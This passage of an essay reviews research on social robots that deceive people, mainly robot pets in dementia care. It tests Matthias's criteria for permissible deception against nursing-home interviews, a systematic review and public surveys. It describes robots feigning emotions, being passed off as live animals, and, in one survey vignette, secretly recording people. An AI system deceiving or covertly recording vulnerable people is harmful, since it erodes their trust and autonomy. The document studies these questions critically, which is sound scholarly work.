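Some of the harms Sharkey and Sharkey have in mind build up from many separate decisions. If robots seem to understand children, education authorities short of teachers may put them in charge of classrooms, where they would have to judge whether a child was misbehaving or ready to learn something new. Children who spend a lot of time with a companion that always agrees with them may get less practice at dealing with other children. Sharkey and Sharkey admit that much of this is speculative, since nobody could ethically run the experiments. Their indirect evidence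 about babies comes from Romanian orphanages and from infant monkeys raised with wire or cloth "mothers". It shows how badly infants do without a real carer, but not much about how they do with a robot as well as their parents.

The evidence about work in nursing homes is better, though it is not about deception. Tamir cites a study by James Wright of a Japanese home that was trying out care robots. The robots did not save labour, and tasks that involved dealing with them replaced tasks that had involved talking to residents. That counts against the fear that robots will soon replace care workers, but residents can evidently lose human company even when no workers are dismissed.

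Harms like these are easy to miss if one judges a deception by its effect on one patient. If a thousand homes each had a robot whose pretended affection helped the resident who used it, each deception might meet Matthias's criteria. Together, however, the deceptions might lead a government to conclude that lonely people no longer need visitors, which would also harm some people who had never owned a robot. Sætra makes a similar point about trust, and argues that preventing its decline will take regulation and greater public awareness as well as ethical conduct by manufacturers.

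Sharkey and Sharkey would put the burden of proof on manufacturers, much as drug companies must show that their products are safe. Before selling a robot for a sensitive use, a company would need convincing evidence that the robot benefits people's well-being. They also suggest a quality mark for robots that pass a set of ethical checks, and a law barring robots that pose as friends from using personal data to sell things.

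They are less keen on having a robot repeatedly remind people that it is only a machine. They doubt that this would prevent attachment, and think it might spoil the comfort some patients get from a robot pet. So they would tolerate some deceptions that a strict reading of Matthias's transparency criterion forbids.

Their comparison with drugs works well for harm to patients, because a trial can measure whether residents with a robot become calmer or lonelier over three months. But a trial can't easily measure whether people across a whole country have started to visit their grandparents less, and by the time anyone could measure this, the robots would already be in the homes.

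## Evidence from dementia care and from surveys

Much of the evidence on how deception affects individual patients comes from dementia care, where staff and relatives were deceiving patients long before robots were introduced. The results help show which deceptions could meet Matthias's four criteria, although the researchers did not set out to test those criteria.

### Therapeutic lies

A therapeutic lie is an untruth told to a person in care for that person's benefit. In an example from Cox and colleagues, someone with dementia asks where a dead parent is, and a carer answers that the parent will come tomorrow. Carers also lie to get people to take their medicine, to avoid aggression and to spend less time on explanations, though saving time helps the carer at least as much as the patient.

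The usual advice changes as dementia progresses. In the early stages, carers try to keep a person in touch with reality by mentioning the year, the weather or the names of relatives. Later, these reminders can be distressing, and the advice becomes more tolerant of lies.

In *Robot Dilemmas*, Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues cite older surveys in which most carers admitted to lying. In a 2006 survey of British nursing-home staff, 93.3% saw advantages in lying and only 1.8% said they never did it. In a 2019 survey of Italian nurses, about one in ten said they never lied. Official guidance varies. Swedish guidelines require staff to tell the truth about what a robot can do. The Newcastle Model, a British approach to dementia care, lets carers lie sparingly in the person's own interest, but not in ways that make people passive and easier to manage.

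Redmalm and colleagues place Matthias among the ethicists who accept white lies that serve patients' interests and fit the way patients make sense of things. Their summary matches the best-interests criterion that Cox and colleagues report, but omits the other three criteria. It also describes Matthias and another author together, so it is hard to tell how much of it is Matthias's own view.

Cox and colleagues complain that Matthias's criteria address neither the precise strategies a robot might use in dementia care nor how people perceive those strategies. They describe a study of Norwegian nursing homes by Christine Øye and Frode Jacobsen, who found that staff told residents white lies, pressured them, offered them rewards and threatened them. Staff also used photographs to distract residents during a wash they might otherwise resist. Some staff put residents in chairs so deep and low that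 they couldn't get up and wander off.

General criteria can be applied to methods they don't list, but applying them here gives an awkward result. The lie about the parent may well be in the patient's best interests and do her no harm, but it only calms her, so it fails the criterion of increased autonomy. Most lies told to comfort someone or get her into the shower would fail it too. Either much of ordinary dementia care is wrong, or robots must meet a higher standard than nurses, or the criterion is too strict. The abstract doesn't settle which, because it deals with false beliefs about machines.

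The complaint is stronger as a practical one. A therapeutic lie works less well the more often a carer uses it, so a robot would have to keep inventing new ones. It would also have to judge who is confused enough to need a lie and who would be better off with the truth. Cox and colleagues doubted whether people would accept a robot with that much freedom. In 2023 they expected better language models to make such lies more feasible. A language model can now easily produce a plausible excuse for an absent parent, but it may still misjudge whether a particular patient should hear one at a given moment.

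They also point out that carers sometimes deceive people because the home is short of staff. Redmalm and colleagues heard of staff who got a resident to take a shower by telling her that visitors were coming, and they regard routine lies of this kind as a warning sign about the institution. A lie told to save time is hard to defend under the best-interests criterion, even if the resident benefits from the shower.

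### Robot pets in nursing homes

Redmalm and colleagues carried out 93 interviews at 13 nursing homes between 2022 and 2024, mostly with nursing assistants, and watched staff at work in eight of the homes. About two-thirds of the interviews touched on robots, usually robot cats and dogs that residents often took for real animals. Staff either told the truth about the robots, stayed vague or lied.

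Staff experience is the best evidence on transparency. Only a few staff said they always explained what the robot was. One assistant nurse who favoured explaining said she could be introducing the same robot cat several times a day, because residents forgot. Another called constant correction "cruel" and compared it to sitting in a cinema beside someone who insists on explaining the special effects.

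Making the robot less lifelike didn't always help either. Some homes switched off the barking and meowing because the noise upset residents who felt they had to respond. One woman whose robot cat was always switched off praised it for being so calm, and kept a bowl of water and cat food for it in her room. If transparency requires the patient herself to understand the deception while it is happening, staff can't reliably achieve it for someone like her. They could at most make sure her family knows, or try to follow what she wanted before she became ill.

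Staff who stayed vague said they were following the resident into her own reality. When one woman's robot dog needed washing, they swapped it for an identical one and acted as if nothing had happened. They never told her an outright lie, but this was still deception, since she presumably thought it was the same dog. Other staff went further, and in one home they gently tossed robot cats into residents' laps so that the cats seemed to be seeking company.

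The risk is that the resident finds out. An assistant nurse had heard from a colleague about a resident who, while stroking a robot cat, noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet. The resident then looked more closely, realised what it was and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" This is the damage to trust that Matthias's abstract describes, though here the resident was angry with the staff. It is only one secondhand story, but complaints are a poor guide to how often deception does harm, because people who never discover a deception don't complain about it.

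In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023) offer evidence on residents' best interests. They analysed 2021 interviews with 22 care professionals and managers at eight Irish nursing homes. Most supported going along with residents who treated the robots as real, and many thought a realistic appearance was an advantage. One professional said that if residents think the cat is real, that must do them good. One woman who might not answer any other question would answer when staff asked how the cat was feeling.

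Koh and colleagues conclude that the ethical literature puts too much emphasis on deception, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The original interviews were about how to introduce pet robots, not about ethics, so staff who didn't object to deception may not have been thinking about it. Only seven of the 22 interviewees had used a pet robot with residents, and the study included no residents. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier article by Koh's group to show that staff become comfortable with robot pets once they have used them, but that article appears to be based on the same interviews, so it adds little independent support.

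The Irish staff also described harms that follow directly from the false belief. One resident kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot cat, although she couldn't walk safely on her own, and became irritated when staff stopped her. Another wouldn't let anyone else hold hers. One professional worried that residents would become distressed when they noticed that the animal never ate or drank, and so wanted staff to introduce it as a robot. Staff generally treated such problems as risks to manage. That is sensible nursing, but a deception that puts someone at risk of falling is hard to reconcile with the no-harm criterion, however well staff manage the risk.

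The woman who talked about the cat is a better case for increased autonomy, because the robot seems to have helped her communicate. But it isn't clear that she had to believe it was alive for it to help. To find out, researchers would have to compare residents who believed the robot was alive with similar residents who enjoyed it knowing it was a robot. Neither Koh's group nor Redmalm's made that comparison.

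### What people with dementia believe

In *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants and 21 different robots to find out which robot features deceive people with dementia and how to tell when this has happened. The features included simulated breathing and heartbeats, blinking, purring, and a robot's statement that it was hungry. Wang and colleagues found too little evidence to say which of these features cause false beliefs.

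One reason is that staff may have caused the beliefs. Only seven of the 26 studies describe how the robot was introduced. In four of these, participants were told it was a robot, but in another, staff handled a robot called Hiro as if it were a human baby. One participant with severe dementia then seemed to check its nappy when it cried, and another participant apologetically explained that she couldn't breastfeed it. It would be hard to blame only the designer for this. None of the 26 studies reports telling participants the truth afterwards.

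Behaviour doesn't reliably show what someone believes. A participant in one study pitied a robot cat for having two broken legs, then added, "Good job it's not real!" Another person took a robot cat for a machine on some days and a live animal on others. People without dementia talk to robots affectionately too. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish people who willingly play along from those who don't realise it is pretence, and consider only the second case a problem.

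The reviewers explain the difference with a theory that divides thinking into two processes. A fast, automatic process takes a purr as a sign of a contented cat, and a slower one checks that impression against what the person knows. Dementia can weaken the checking, so the first impression goes uncorrected. This explanation is plausible, but it is the reviewers' interpretation, and the 26 studies did not test it.

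The review is also relevant to the best-interests criterion. Many of the studies describe calmer, happier or more talkative participants, but only nine measured benefits quantitatively, and several of those found no statistically significant improvement in well-being or symptoms. The studies measured possible harms even less well. Some participants became distressed because they thought a meowing robot cat wanted something they couldn't give it, and one screamed when staff took a robot dog away for cleaning.

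In the fourteen studies that report how severe participants' dementia was, fewer than one in seven participants had severe dementia, although such people are probably the easiest to deceive. Most of what is known about participants' reactions comes from carers and researchers, even though many people with mild dementia could have described their own experience.

Wang and colleagues suggest introducing a robot by what it does, for example by mentioning the sensors in its whiskers, and then going along with a resident's mistake without encouraging it. They would still allow an unwitting deception if its therapeutic benefits greatly exceeded its risks. Their standard is looser than Matthias's list, since a large enough benefit could justify a deception that didn't increase the resident's autonomy. They leave open who should decide and whose interests might influence the decision.

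### What observers approve of

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people online to judge a robot's behaviour. Each person read one of three stories, written to match Danaher's three kinds of deception.

| What the robot does | Kind of deception | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to an elderly woman that her dead husband is still alive | External state | +22.7 | 62.4 |
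| Secretly records people while working as a housekeeper in a rented home | Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 |
| Says it is in pain while helping to move a heavy object in a shop | Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 |

The lie about the husband was the only deception that people approved of on average, though answers varied widely. When asked how they would justify it, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing the woman's feelings. These answers resemble Matthias's criteria of no harm and best interests, but the respondents were guessing how the lie would affect her.

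The robot that claims to be in pain is closest to the cases in Matthias's abstract. Respondents found its claim about as deceptive as the lie, which counts against Danaher's view that pretended feelings are usually not deception, at least as a description of how people use the word. But the story wasn't set in health care, and the robot's complaint meant another worker had to take over. People might judge a robot less harshly if it claimed to be pleased when a patient took her tablets.

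Matthias asks about manufacturers, but most people who read about the lie or the pain named no deceiver other than the robot. The hidden recording was the only case in which most people blamed someone else, usually the owner of the rented home.

In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues surveyed Americans in early 2023 about a case that fits the autonomy criterion unusually well. A robot is teaching a 70-year-old patient to sort pills, a skill that would make the patient more independent. The patient may get frustrated and give up, so the robot could offer false encouragement when the sorting goes badly.

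Respondents opposed the deception in 86% of answers when they read about it, and in 77% when they also watched a video. When the teacher was human, they opposed it in 76%. Each person answered about seven questions on pill-sorting. The 573 answers in the written robot survey came from 82 people, so the statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is.

Respondents who rejected false encouragement altogether most often said that a mistake with pills could injure or kill the patient. Some respondents added that the patient wouldn't learn the task. They have a point, since someone who wrongly believes she can sort her pills is less independent than she thinks. Opinion was much more evenly divided when the robot was only letting an older adult win at the board game Connect 4, though some people found even that patronising.

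Together, the two surveys suggest that people care more about harm than about autonomy. Respondents tended to accept a lie about a dead husband, which does nothing for the woman's autonomy, and rejected false praise that was meant to increase a patient's independence. The comparison is rough, because the surveys used different people, stories and questions.

None of this shows whether either deception is permissible. Suppose all of a man's colleagues approve of someone secretly reading his diary to check that he isn't depressed. He can still object, because it is his diary. Similarly, the woman in the story doesn't lose her claim to the truth just because several dozen strangers, who know her husband is dead and aren't being deceived themselves, would rather she didn't hear it. If they approve because they believe the lie prevents harm, their approval is only as well founded as that belief.

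Surveys can still warn a manufacturer that customers will feel betrayed by a hidden camera, and they could help find out what people would want for themselves. Redmalm and colleagues cite an argument by Karin Jongsma and Mark Schweda that carers should ask what a person with dementia would have chosen while still able to decide. Rosero's respondents were 37 years old on average and judged what a robot did to somebody else. Asking older people whether they would want such a lie told to them, and recording the answer, would come much closer to meeting the transparency criterion.

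### People who met the robot

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, studied users instead of onlookers. At two British retirement villages, a humanoid robot called Pepper taught residents about the ancient and modern wonders of the world. Each resident had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks. Ten people met both an emotive Pepper, which changed its voice and gestures to seem happy or sad, and a neutral one. Four met only the neutral version.

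The main question for Matthias's no-harm criterion is whether the pretended emotions misled people or made them too attached. Among the ten who met both versions, van Maris and colleagues found no significant differences in attachment, trust or how intelligent the robot seemed. As a group, those ten saw Pepper as more of a social being than the other four did, but this was one barely significant result among 13 measures and could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the study could also have missed a real effect.

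Attachment was mostly low or moderate. The two people who became strongly attached had both met the emotive robot. After the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception, three of the 14 said Pepper had been deceptive. All three accepted the deception because without it the robot would have seemed too much like a machine. Most of the others said they had never taken it for anything but a machine.

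Approval from these three counts for more than approval from a stranger, because they were judging something that had happened to them. But they gave it only afterwards, and two of the three were the people who had become strongly attached, which may have made them forgiving. Pepper's emotions were also deliberately mild, and nothing important depended on whether anyone believed in them. Van Maris and colleagues hoped to prepare for research with people who have dementia, but they excluded the results of two participants who had scored poorly on a test of memory and reasoning.
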